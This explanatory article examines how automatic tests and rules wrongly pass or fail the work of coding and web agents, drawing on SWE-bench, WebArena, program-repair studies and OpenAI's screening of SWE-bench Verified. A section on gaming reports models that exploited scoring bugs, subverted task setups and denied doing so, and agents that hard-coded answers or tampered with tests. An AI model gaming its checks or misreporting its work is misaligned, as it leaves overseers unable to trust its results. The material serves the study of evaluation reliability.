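# False positives in automatic success checks for coding and web agents

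## How agents' work is scored, and how a score can be wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result. Coding agents edit files and run commands in a software project. Web agents click, type and move between pages in a browser. To compare agents, researchers run them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and report the share each agent completes. Developers also train agents on similar tasks, rewarding the model for successful attempts.

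Both uses need a verdict on every attempt, and there are usually far too many attempts for people to judge, so an automatic check judges them instead. For coding tasks, the check is usually a set of tests, small programs that run the repaired software and compare what it does with what it should do. For web tasks, it is usually a hand-written rule about the agent's answer or the state the agent left the site in. The result is a pass or a fail, and either can be wrong. A *false positive* is an attempt that passes although it does not do what the task asked, or breaks something else. A *false negative* is an attempt that fails although it does what the task asked.

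Much of the evidence on these errors comes from two benchmarks of 2023 and their descendants: SWE-bench for coding and WebArena for the web.

### From a GitHub issue to a pass or a fail

GitHub is a website where programmers keep and discuss their projects' code. Each project's files form a repository. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an *issue*. A programmer with a solution submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they are satisfied. Careful programmers include tests in the pull request to show that the change works.

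SWE-bench depends on that habit. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed test files, which left about 11,400. They then put each candidate through the same steps:

1. Restore the repository to its state just before the pull request.
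2. Split the pull request into two patches (a patch is a file that lists lines to add and remove). The *test patch* holds the changes to test files. The *reference patch*, also called the gold patch, holds the rest.
3. Apply the test patch alone, run the tests in the files it touches, and record which pass.
4. Apply the reference patch as well and run the same tests again.

*Fail-to-pass* tests fail before the reference patch and pass after it, so they check whether a new patch fixes the issue. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both times, so they check that the new patch hasn't broken what already worked. Jimenez and colleagues removed every candidate task that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install and run. They also tried to remove tasks whose tests call a function that the reference patch introduces, since nobody could guess the function's name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks.

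The agent receives the repository as it stood before the fix and the text of the issue, with any comments posted before work on the pull request began. It does not see the tests or the reference patch. It outputs a patch, which may solve the problem differently from the original programmer's. The scoring program takes a fresh copy of the old repository, applies the test patch and then the agent's patch, runs the tests, and looks up each fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in the results. The task counts as resolved if all of these tests passed, and as unresolved if any of them failed or is missing from the output. Nobody reads the agent's patch as part of the scoring.

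For most tasks, a single test provides the only evidence that the agent has fixed the issue. In the median task, the reference patch changes about 15 lines in one function, and the suite has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

### From an instruction to a rule about a website

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built WebArena, a set of working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and an online store's management pages, along with tools such as a map. The copies run on the researcher's own machines and reset to a fixed state, so every agent starts with the same sites. The agent sees the open tabs and the current page's address and content. The team wrote 812 tasks from 241 templates, which are sentences with blanks that they filled in several ways.

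The team had to write the check for every task themselves, because these tasks have no merged pull request to supply a test. For tasks that ask a question, two people recorded the right answer and a third settled disagreements. One of three functions then compares the agent's answer with the recorded one. `exact_match` requires an identical string. `must_include` requires only that the recorded string appear somewhere in the answer. `fuzzy_match` gives both answers to a language model, GPT-4 in the original version, which judges whether they mean the same thing.

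Other tasks ask the agent to reach a page or to change something on the site. For these a short program first fetches the thing that matters, such as the address of the final page, a database entry or the text of the newest post, and the check then applies `exact_match` or `must_include` to it. Zhou and colleagues give five worked examples:

| Task | What the check looks at | What passes |
|---|---|---|
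| Name the customer with the most cancellations | the answer | exactly "Samantha Jones" |
| Find the name and email that go with a phone number | the answer | anything containing "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| Compare walking and driving times between two places | the answer | anything GPT-4 judges equivalent to "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min" |
| Open the merge requests assigned to me | the final page's address | exactly the address of the list filtered by the user's name |
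| Ask on the forum whether I need a car in New York | the newest post | an address containing "/f/nyc" and a text containing "a car in NYC" |

A few tasks are deliberately impossible. In one, the agent must find the shop's contact number, which is not on the site. The recorded answer is "N/A", and the agent passes if it reports that the task cannot be done.

### Why neither kind of check is complete

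A test runs the program on particular inputs and compares the results with particular expectations, but a correct program does everything it ought to do. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a finite test suite samples only part of that behaviour, and that a test can run a changed line of code without checking the behaviour that the change affects. Adding tests enlarges the sample but doesn't make it complete. *SWE-Proof* (2026) contrasts testing with machine-checked proof, which can establish that no input violates a formal specification. Researchers in program repair have long called a patch that passes its tests *plausible* rather than correct, though *passing patch* means the same and is easier to remember.

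SWE-bench narrows the sample further because it runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, as Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They also give a clear example of a false positive, though its cause is a missing test rather than one that SWE-bench left out. A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that creating a point with the ordinary coordinates 1 and 2 crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was switched off. The crash happened because, with evaluation off, the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number returned something that Python treats as true, whatever the number was.

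The reference patch explicitly checks whether the imaginary part is zero. The patch from CodeStory, a coding agent, skips the safety check whenever evaluation is off. This stops the crash and the tests pass, but SymPy will now accept a point with an imaginary coordinate, which it should reject. No test in the benchmark's suite covers that case.

A check can also make the opposite error and reject a correct solution. One issue in pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, is a request for type hints in the diagrams it draws. The reference patch adds a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name even though the issue never mentions it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many valid solutions fail on the import alone. The filter against unguessable names evidently did not remove this task. *What the Specification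 Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) calls the mismatch a specification-oracle gap, a term that also covers file paths and exact messages missing from the task description.

Both errors arise because the tests come from one programmer's solution to one problem. The tests can miss cases that the programmer did not think to try, or require details that the programmer happened to choose.

A web rule has a related weakness, because it encodes only the outcomes its author foresaw. In the forum task in the table, a post in the right forum that reads "I am selling a car in NYC" would pass because it contains the phrase, while a post asking whether one needs a car in New York City would fail. In the phone-number task, an agent that pasted the shop's entire customer list into its answer would pass. Neither rule checks the agent's other actions, so deleting an old post before writing the new one would not change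 the verdict.

An agent that gives up too easily can also pass impossible tasks without deserving to, because giving up is the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible. With the instruction, its success on impossible tasks rose from 44.44% to 77.78%, but it also declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Some of the extra passes therefore probably came from quitting early rather than from noticing what the site lacked. Later designs match answers more strictly. For example, WebArena-Verified, from the business-software company ServiceNow, replaces substring search with exact comparison by data type.

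### Counting the errors

Suppose that a careful expert has established, for every attempt, whether it really did what the task asked. Each attempt then falls into one of four boxes:

| | Attempt is correct | Attempt is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Check passes it** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Check fails it** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Four rates follow from these counts, and they differ in what they divide by.

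- *Precision* is the share of passes that are correct: TP / (TP + FP).
- *Recall* is the share of correct attempts that pass: TP / (TP + FN).
- The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong attempts that pass: FP / (FP + TN).
- The *false negative rate* is the share of correct attempts that fail: FN / (TP + FN), or one minus recall.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of passes that are wrong, which is one minus precision, and the literature doesn't use the term consistently. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a "false-positive rate" of 1.85% because 4 of the 216 patches that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution turned out to be wrong. Its denominator includes only passes, whereas the false positive rate as defined above divides by all wrong patches, including those the tests caught. The two figures can differ widely, and the gap depends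 on how hard the tasks are for the agent.

To see why, let p be the share of attempts that are correct, a the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. Correct attempts that pass make up p(1 − b) of all attempts. Wrong attempts that pass make up (1 − p)a. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

precision = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

Suppose a check wrongly fails 10% of correct attempts and wrongly passes 10% of incorrect ones (a = b = 0.1), and an agent solves 30% of its tasks. Of 1,000 attempts, 300 are correct, and 270 of those pass. The other 700 are wrong, and 70 of those pass. So 270 of the 340 passes are correct, a precision of about 79%. If the same agent attempts 1,000 harder tasks and solves only 5% of them, 45 of its 50 correct attempts pass, and so do 95 of its 950 wrong ones. Precision falls to 45 out of 140, or about 32%, even though the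 check's error rates haven't changed.

Passing this check multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by (1 − b)/a, which here is 9. Odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7, and odds of 1 to 19 become only 9 to 19.

On hard tasks, false positives lower precision much more than false negatives do. With p at 0.05, removing every false negative would raise precision only from 32% to 34%. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.01 would instead raise it to 83%.

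In the headline score, the two errors partly offset each other, since wrong passes raise the score and wrong failures lower it. In the examples above, the agent that solves 30% of its tasks gets a pass rate of 34%, and the agent that solves 5% gets 14%, nearly three times its true rate. The errors cancel when an agent solves half its tasks. Above that, the same check understates success: an agent that solves 80% gets a pass rate of 74%, although 97% of its passes are sound. A score can therefore be too low overall even though some of the passes in it are wrong, so two studies of the same benchmark may only seem to contradict each other.

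The formula treats a and b as fixed, which is not quite true of real checks. The false positive rate depends on what the wrong attempts look like. A patch that changes nothing cannot pass a fail-to-pass test, but a patch that fails only in a rare case may well pass every test. An error rate measured on a weak agent's clumsy mistakes may therefore not hold for a stronger agent's subtle ones.

### Honest mistakes and gaming

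CodeStory's SymPy patch was a poor fix, but it was an attempt at the problem. An agent can also pass by manipulating the check, which evaluators call reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the task's setup. The models did not misunderstand the task, since they disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

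Researchers who study gaming have had to define it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) labels code as honest if it tries to meet the whole specification, even when it runs slowly, only approximates the answer or gets it wrong. This rule works well for clear cases, but some code is harder to classify. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests, and kept other tests hidden. They counted writing the expected answers into the code or tampering with the tests as hacking. They kept a separate category for *heuristic solutions*, such as code that works out small cases properly and returns 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right.

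On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, Anthropic's Claude Code, running a 2025 model, made legitimate but incorrect attempts 35.2% of the time, wrote heuristic solutions 20.7% of the time, and hard-coded answers 2.1% of the time. Three heuristic solutions passed every test, including the hidden tests, but no hard-coded solution did. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that a heuristic may be a "best effort" by an agent that could not solve the problem, and the code alone probably cannot show whether it was.

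An agent's motive doesn't change what its score means. NIST, the US standards agency, takes this position on cheating in evaluations when the question is whether a benchmark measures what it should. It considers whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. In the table of four counts, a wrong solution that passes because the agent gamed the check is a false positive like any other.

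Gaming and false positives overlap only in part, and they need different remedies. NIST mentions agents on a version of SWE-bench that found information about the future state of the code in the repository's history. An agent that copies the real fix from there has cheated, but its patch is correct. Hiding the tests and locking down the scoring code makes gaming harder, but it doesn't catch an agent's honest mistake that no test covers. The subject here is honest mistakes of this kind, which would remain even if no agent ever cheated.

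### Where researchers disagree

Some think that passes overstate success. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) finds that one in five passing patches from leading agents is wrong on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened by hand. Others think the bigger problem is that checks reject good work, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Another objection is that tests set too low a standard even when they work as intended. *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) finds that 221 of 644 repairs that passed their functional tests violated requirements drawn from real code reviews. Researchers also disagree about whether wrong verdicts matter for training, where they might teach a model bad habits or might average out as noise. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding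 Agents?* (2026) approaches this question by adding 493 tests to a training set to catch its false positives.

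## The case that many passing patches are wrong

Researchers who read passing patches or test them further keep finding wrong ones. They attribute this to a limit of test suites in general, not to one badly built benchmark. A test suite tries only a few inputs, and usually far more patches handle those inputs than fix the bug. On this view, some wrong patches will always pass and raise the score, and the score alone doesn't show how many there are.

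### Program repair before language models

The argument predates coding agents and comes from automated program repair, a field that builds tools to fix bugs without a programmer. The most common kind of tool starts with a program that fails at least one of its tests, makes many small edits, and accepts any edit that makes every test pass. GenProg, a well-known example, deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the program, and recombines the edits that pass the most tests. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

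Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the 414 patches behind that result. They first ran each patch on the tests it had supposedly passed, and 304 failed. The scoring program had wrongly counted these patches as passing. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code, whatever image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the scoring program used the patched copy of PHP to run the test script, so a patch that crashed PHP could also crash the script, and the crash counted as a pass.

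The other 110 patches passed their tests, and Qi and colleagues called these plausible. Only 5 were correct, and they repaired just 2 of the 105 bugs. Two similar tools did little better, with 4 correct patches out of 44 and 3 out of 27. These verdicts are hard to dispute because Qi and colleagues had a test for each wrong patch that exposed its fault.

Of the 110 patches, 104 amounted to deleting code or making the program return or exit early. Often only the failing test used a particular feature, so removing the feature made that test pass without causing others to fail. One libtiff bug made a guard against integer overflow trigger when it shouldn't. The patches for it removed the guard, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine.

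Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 of the bugs and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. They also reran GenProg with a corrected scoring program and extra tests that caught its earlier wrong patches. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests to catch those, it produced none.

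*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examines the sets of patches that two later repair tools search through. For a given bug, the set typically contained at most one correct patch and orders of magnitude more wrong patches that passed every test. A tool that stops at the first passing patch is therefore likely to stop at a wrong one.

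### One wrong patch and the input that exposes it

Also in 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the same weakness under controlled conditions in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had submitted as homework. Each program had two separate test suites. The instructor wrote one from the task description, and a tool generated the other to run every branch of a model solution. Smith and colleagues gave a repair tool one suite and scored its patches on the other.

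GenProg's median patch passed all the instructor-written tests given to the tool, but only 75% of the generated tests. For programs that already passed most of their tests, the repair tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. The students' own fixes showed the same problem, so it is not limited to automated repair.

One of the patches is small enough to follow in full. The assignment was to return the median, or middle value, of three whole numbers. A student's program failed one of the six generated tests, and GenProg, working from those six, produced a patch that passed them all. The patched program applies these rules in order:

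1. If the first number equals either of the others, or lies between a smaller third and a larger second, return the first.
2. Otherwise, if the second number is smaller than the first, return the third.
3. Otherwise, if the second number equals the third or lies between the other two, return the second.
4. Otherwise, if the third number lies between a smaller first and a larger second, return the third.

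| Test input | Median | Program's answer | Rule that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Rule 2 is wrong because the third number isn't always the median when the second is smaller than the first. Only one test reaches this rule, and in that test the third number happens to be the median. Given 6, 2 and 8 the program returns 8, and given 8, 6 and 2 it returns 2, although the median is 6 both times. Both inputs are in the instructor's suite, where the student's buggy program passes six of the seven tests and the "repaired" one passes five.

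### Reading the patches of an early coding agent

GenProg's record does not carry over directly to coding agents. GenProg had only the tests to guide its edits, whereas an agent on SWE-bench reads a description of the problem and never sees the tests that will score its patch. Wang and colleagues caution that conclusions about the older tools may not apply for that reason. Since nothing steers the agent's patches towards gaps in the tests, one would expect fewer wrong passes, though this still had to be checked.

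*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to check whether passing patches were correct. The researchers studied patches from SWE-agent, which works on a repository through typed commands, with GPT-4 as its model. SWE-bench listed 286 of the 2,294 tasks as resolved by this agent, and the researchers kept the 251 whose logs confirmed that every test had passed. Three of them independently compared each patch with the reference patch and the issue, and the whole group discussed any disagreement. They attributed 78 of the 251 passes (31.08%) to weak tests.

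Aleithan's master's thesis (2025), which has the same title, gives 24.70%. The patches are the same 251, but the thesis sorts them differently:

| | 2024 paper | 2025 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 19 |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 33 |
| Change to an unrelated file or function | 9 | 10 |
| **All put down to weak tests** | **78** | **62** |
| Solution or hint given in the issue or its comments | 82 | 84 |
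| Remainder, counted as correct | 91 | 105 |

The thesis adds a category for issues that only hint at the solution, but this hardly changes the total for leaks. The weak-test total fell by 16 patches, of which a net 14 were reclassified as correct. The count of incorrect fixes dropped by two fifths even though the patches were the same, so these verdicts depend heavily on who reads the patches and how strictly.

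The paper's own example of an incorrect fix shows how someone reading a patch can misjudge it. Django, a framework for building websites, has an "ordered set" that stores its members as the keys of a dictionary. The issue asked for a way to go through the set backwards. The reference patch reverses the dictionary, and the model's patch reverses the dictionary's keys. In Python, going backwards through a dictionary yields its keys in reverse order, so by this description both patches return the same members in the same order and should pass the tests. Aleithan and colleagues nevertheless say that the two patches produce entirely different outputs.

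A change in a different file from the reference patch is also weak evidence that a patch is wrong. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches, 45 of which differed textually from the developers' versions, and some of those changed a different place in the code.

The best-known result from *SWE-Bench+*, a fall in the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, reflects more than false positives. It also excludes the 35 tasks with unconfirmed logs and the patches that copied leaked solutions, even though a copied correct answer is still correct. Removing only the 78 weak-test cases from the 251 confirmed passes would lower the score from 10.9% to 7.5% of tasks. The study established that wrong passes are common enough to be worth counting, but its count is imprecise because it relied on manual reading.

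### Running the tests that SWE-bench leaves out

In a study that appeared at ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference, Wang and colleagues checked patches mostly by running them instead of reading them. They used the 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified: CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands.

SWE-bench skips the test files that the original pull request left unchanged, so a patch can break a feature those files cover and still pass. In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues ran every existing test file in the repository, once with the agent's patch and once with the reference patch, and looked for tests that passed with the reference patch but failed with the agent's. To exclude tests that fail at random, they repeated each of these tests 20 times on the reference version. They also ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as stray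 spaces at the end of a line.

| Agent | Passing patches | Failed when all tests ran | Official score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| Learn-by-interact | 301 | 23 | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 53.0% | 49.2% |

Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed, and the average score fell by 4.5 percentage points. One of the 68 was a CodeStory patch for Django, which encodes the data it keeps about each visitor's session. The patch was supposed to make Django use its older encoding when a site had chosen an older hashing method. It passed the tests in the changed files but failed a test elsewhere of the function that decodes the older format. This suggests that the patch's encoding did not match the format that function decodes.

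This is the strongest evidence in the study because the project's developers wrote the tests, the reference patch passes them, and the test files were already in the repository, where the agent could have run them. SWE-bench could also easily remove this source of error by running the test files it now skips.

### Searching for an input on which two patches differ

A patch can pass every test the developers ever wrote and still be wrong. To look for such cases, Wang and colleagues reasoned that a wrong patch must behave differently from the reference patch on some input. They built PatchDiff, a program that searches for one. It works in five steps:

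1. Skip any patch that is identical to the reference patch apart from comments.
2. Run the existing tests on both versions and record the chain of function calls that leads from each test to the changed code. The first function in the chain that is not itself part of a test becomes a *target*. Developers test such functions directly, so they usually have definite expectations of them.
3. Keep at most ten targets, preferring those with the shortest chains, and gather the code around them.
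4. Give a language model, GPT-4o mini, the two patches and this code. Ask it to work out how the patches affect the target, and then to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. The model gives ten answers for each target and has two chances to repair tests that fail with both patches.
5. Run each remaining test 20 times on each version. Keep it only if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other. Discard tests that call anything other than the target directly.

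PatchDiff's search found, for example, that CodeStory's SymPy patch accepts imaginary coordinates. The issue concerned a point with the coordinates 1 and 2, which the patch handles correctly even though it skips the safety check. PatchDiff's test creates a point from the imaginary unit and 1, with automatic evaluation switched off. SymPy correctly raises an error with the reference patch but creates the point with CodeStory's patch.

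PatchDiff found differences from the reference patch in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Running all the developers' tests had caught only 45 of these, so 215 were new. Wang and colleagues also tried two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 of the patches. Neither produced a test that distinguished a patch from its reference, while PatchDiff did so for 56. The comparison somewhat overstates PatchDiff's advantage, because Pynguin generated tests for only 3 of the patches and CoverUp for 40.

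### What the wrong patches got wrong

A differing patch is suspect but not necessarily wrong, so Wang and colleagues judged a sample of 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand. The first author read the issue, the two patches and the test results, and consulted a second author when the answer was unclear. A patch counted as correct if it did what the issue asked without introducing errors. By this standard, 22 patches were wrong, 4 were correct, and 51 remained undecided.

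The 22 wrong patches fall into four kinds:

| Kind of error | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the issue in a way that breaks something else | 11 | SymPy accepts a point with an imaginary coordinate |
| Solves the issue for some inputs only | 6 | A clustering method in the scikit-learn library should accept any fraction between 0 and 1 for one setting, but still fails for some of them |
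| Solves the issue and adds an unrelated, harmful change | 3 | A repeated line in Django puts each item into a list twice |
| Contains a plain coding mistake | 2 | SymPy code tries to catch a type of error that nothing defines |

In 14 of the 22 cases, the agent fixed the problem that the user reported but broke something else. The fail-to-pass tests correctly confirmed the fix, but the pass-to-pass tests missed the damage. SWE-bench runs only a few test files, and an agent may well change behaviour that they do not cover.

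Agents also tended to do too much. Wang and colleagues traced each difference across all 77 patches to the change that caused it. In 36 cases the agent's patch and the reference patch changed the same behaviour in different ways, and in 16 they shared no changes. In 21 cases the agent had added a change that the reference patch lacks, such as special handling for an unusual input, and in only 4 had it left one out. Faulty additions account for 8 of the 22 wrong patches. A reviewer short of time could reasonably start with whatever a patch changes beyond the issue.

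### How many of the differences are errors

A patch can behave differently from the reference patch without being wrong, because the reference is only one programmer's solution. For 2 of the 4 correct patches in the sample, the behaviour differed because the reference patch did something extra that the issue did not call for. For the other 2, PatchDiff's test used an input that nobody should supply and for which the program has no proper behaviour.

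The 51 undecided patches are the hardest to judge. One of them addresses a crash in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. The crash occurred when a user tried to save a figure object to a file, because part of the figure, its "canvas", could not be saved. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out and sets it to nothing when the figure is loaded again, a common way to handle the problem. With the reference patch, the canvas is still available after loading. The issue does not specify what should happen to the canvas. A maintainer could settle such a question. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports maintainers' verdicts on 296 patches, but on the broader question of whether they would accept each patch.

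The sample looks weaker still without the patches that the developers' own tests had already caught, which make up 11 of the 22 wrong ones. PatchDiff supplied the only evidence for 66 patches, of which 11 were wrong, 4 were correct and 51 were undecided. About one in six of these patches has so far proved wrong, but that share could rise a good deal if the undecided ones are resolved.

Wang and colleagues estimate that about 74 of the 260 differing patches are wrong, based on a sample in which 22 of 77 were wrong. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests even though PatchDiff found no difference. The estimated total of 97 wrong patches is about 11% of the 877 that passed. Counting them as correct inflates the three agents' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average (the abstract gives 6.2).

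This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If they were all wrong, the share would be about 31% and the inflation about 18 points. With the margin of error that Wang and colleagues give for a sample of this size, 11% becomes a range of roughly 8% to 14%. Wu and colleagues prefer the raw counts to the extrapolation, which holds only if the 77 patches represent the rest. The 11% may also be too low, because PatchDiff used a small model and at most ten functions for each patch, so it may have missed some differences.

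Wang and colleagues also report that scores would fall by 17.3 points on average if all 260 differing patches were rejected. That figure treats every difference as an error, so it is an upper limit on the inflation PatchDiff's findings could imply and a poor estimate of the actual amount.

Other work suggests that differences from a reference deserve attention even when people have already approved a patch. Wu and colleagues describe a study of an older set of Java bugs in which generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches labeled correct. Closer inspection showed that 6 were false alarms and 10 were wrong patches that people had missed when reading them. People also disagree with one another. When 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgments on each, all five agreed on only 118.

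A recent recheck shows that the same uncertainty affects larger counts. The strengthened tests behind Yu and colleagues' one-in-five figure derive from the reference patch, so a patch they reject may differ from it without being wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) took 90 passing Django patches, 60 of which the strengthened tests had rejected. They and several AI agents checked every label against written rules. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a code-review tool, so they have some interest in finding wrong patches.

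Of the 60 rejected patches, 8 turned out to be correct. Seven had failed because the test required a detail that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message, and the eighth had failed because the test itself was broken. In the same recheck, Shen and colleagues found that 3 of the 30 patches that had passed both the original and the strengthened tests were wrong. For each of the 3, they identified an input that the reference patch handles but the agent's patch does not, and that neither test suite contains.

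That left 55 wrong patches. A language model classified 32 of them as cases where the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. The other 23 are hard to attribute to ambiguity in the issue. Whether the 32 count as false positives depends on how much an agent should infer from an ambiguous issue.

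## The case that tests mostly fail correct work

Ambiguous issues can also cause tests to reject working fixes, because the tests may require a detail that the issue left open. OpenAI has said since 2024 that this happens often, based mostly on studies of tasks that its models failed. If so, scores understate what agents can do, and nobody can learn much about the best models from the tasks they still fail.

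The complaint is stronger when agents are better. Consider the same check, which misjudges 10% of correct attempts and 10% of incorrect ones. An agent that solves 30% of its tasks will fail this check on 660 of 1,000 attempts, and only 30 of those failures are correct work. An agent that solves 90% will fail on 180, and 90 of those are correct. Half of the stronger agent's failures are therefore unfair, although the check is the same.

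### How OpenAI screened SWE-bench

OpenAI adopted SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous abilities, as one measure of how well a model can act on its own. A score that is too low is a safety problem because the company could underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives three reasons why some tasks were hard or impossible, all of which produce false negatives: the tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue, the issue was too vague, or the software would not install reliably, so tests failed regardless of the patch.

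In one example from scikit-learn, a user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether he was missing something. A programmer might reasonably respond by making the setting work, but the test requires a warning that the setting is deprecated, with exact wording that includes two version numbers. The maintainers settled on that wording in a pull request discussion that the agent never sees.

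To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench recruited 93 developers with experience in Python. The screening went as follows:

1. OpenAI's engineers labelled 50 tasks themselves and used them to test each prospective annotator.
2. Three annotators independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. They saw the issue, the reference patch and the test patch.
3. Each annotator gave the issue and the fail-to-pass tests a label from 0 to 3, and could report any other major problem.
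4. OpenAI kept the harshest of the three labels. It dropped every task with a 2 or 3 on either question, or with another major problem.
5. From the tasks that remained, it took as many as it could of those that would need more than an hour's work, and filled the set up to 500 at random.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* define the labels roughly like this:

| Label | Issue | Tests |
|---|---|---|
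| 0 | Clear about what a solution must do | Accept every possible solution |
| 1 | Leaves gaps, but has a sensible reading | Accept most correct solutions, but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague enough to allow different readings | May reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow or too broad, or about something else |

Annotators flagged 38.3% of the tasks for a vague issue description and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Counting other problems as well, OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks. That left about 540, so the last step removed very few. OpenAI concedes that the filter was probably too strict, since a single annotator could remove a task.

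With the best agent software, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Part of the increase may come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest groups. OpenAI took this as a sign that it had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones. The rise fits that explanation, but scores would also have risen if the filter had happened to favour lenient tests.

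### What the annotators were not asked

The part of the instructions about tests has the heading "False Negatives", and the form has no question about whether the tests would accept a wrong fix. Annotators could report that problem only under "other issues". OpenAI's announcement lists easily gamed tests as an example of what belonged there, but OpenAI did not instruct annotators to look for them. It designed the screening to find vague issue descriptions and tests that reject valid fixes, not to remove tests that accept wrong ones, although the word "Verified" may suggest otherwise.

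A task that OpenAI presents as a good one shows the difference. SymPy's function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the fail-to-pass test checks that this expression now gives the right result. An annotator gave the task the best label on both questions and wrote that the test would cover all possible solutions. That fairly answers the question on the form, but a patch that repairs this expression and leaves similar ones broken would also pass. Tests that check less can reject fewer valid fixes, so the screening may even have favoured them.

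### The tasks that o3 kept failing

The best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It ran o3, one of its reasoning models, 64 times on each task and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each one, and a further team rechecked every problem that an engineer flagged. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138, which comes to 82 tasks:

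| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which require behaviour that the issue does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |

The name "wide" is unfortunate, because it suggests a test that lets too much through. Wide tests, like narrow ones, fail correct work.

OpenAI's example of a narrow test is the pylint task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The user wanted pyreverse, pylint's tool for drawing class diagrams, to show "a : String" for an argument `a` with a type hint marking it as text. An agent can do this by reading the hint where pyreverse draws the diagram, without creating a function called `get_annotation`. But the test file imports that function at the top, so Python stops with an error before running any of the file's tests, and the task counts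 as unresolved even if the diagram is exactly what the user wanted.

OpenAI's example of wide tests involves the SymPy function `nthroot_mod`. Given whole numbers a, n and p, it finds values of x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. A user reported that the function left out x = 0, which is always a solution when p divides a exactly, as with a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. Adding the missing root would resolve that issue, but the original pull request also closed two others and, according to its summary, added support for composite (non-prime) values of p. The tests cover all three issues, while the agent sees only the one about the missing root. OpenAI's models often fixed what that issue described and then failed the tests for the other two.

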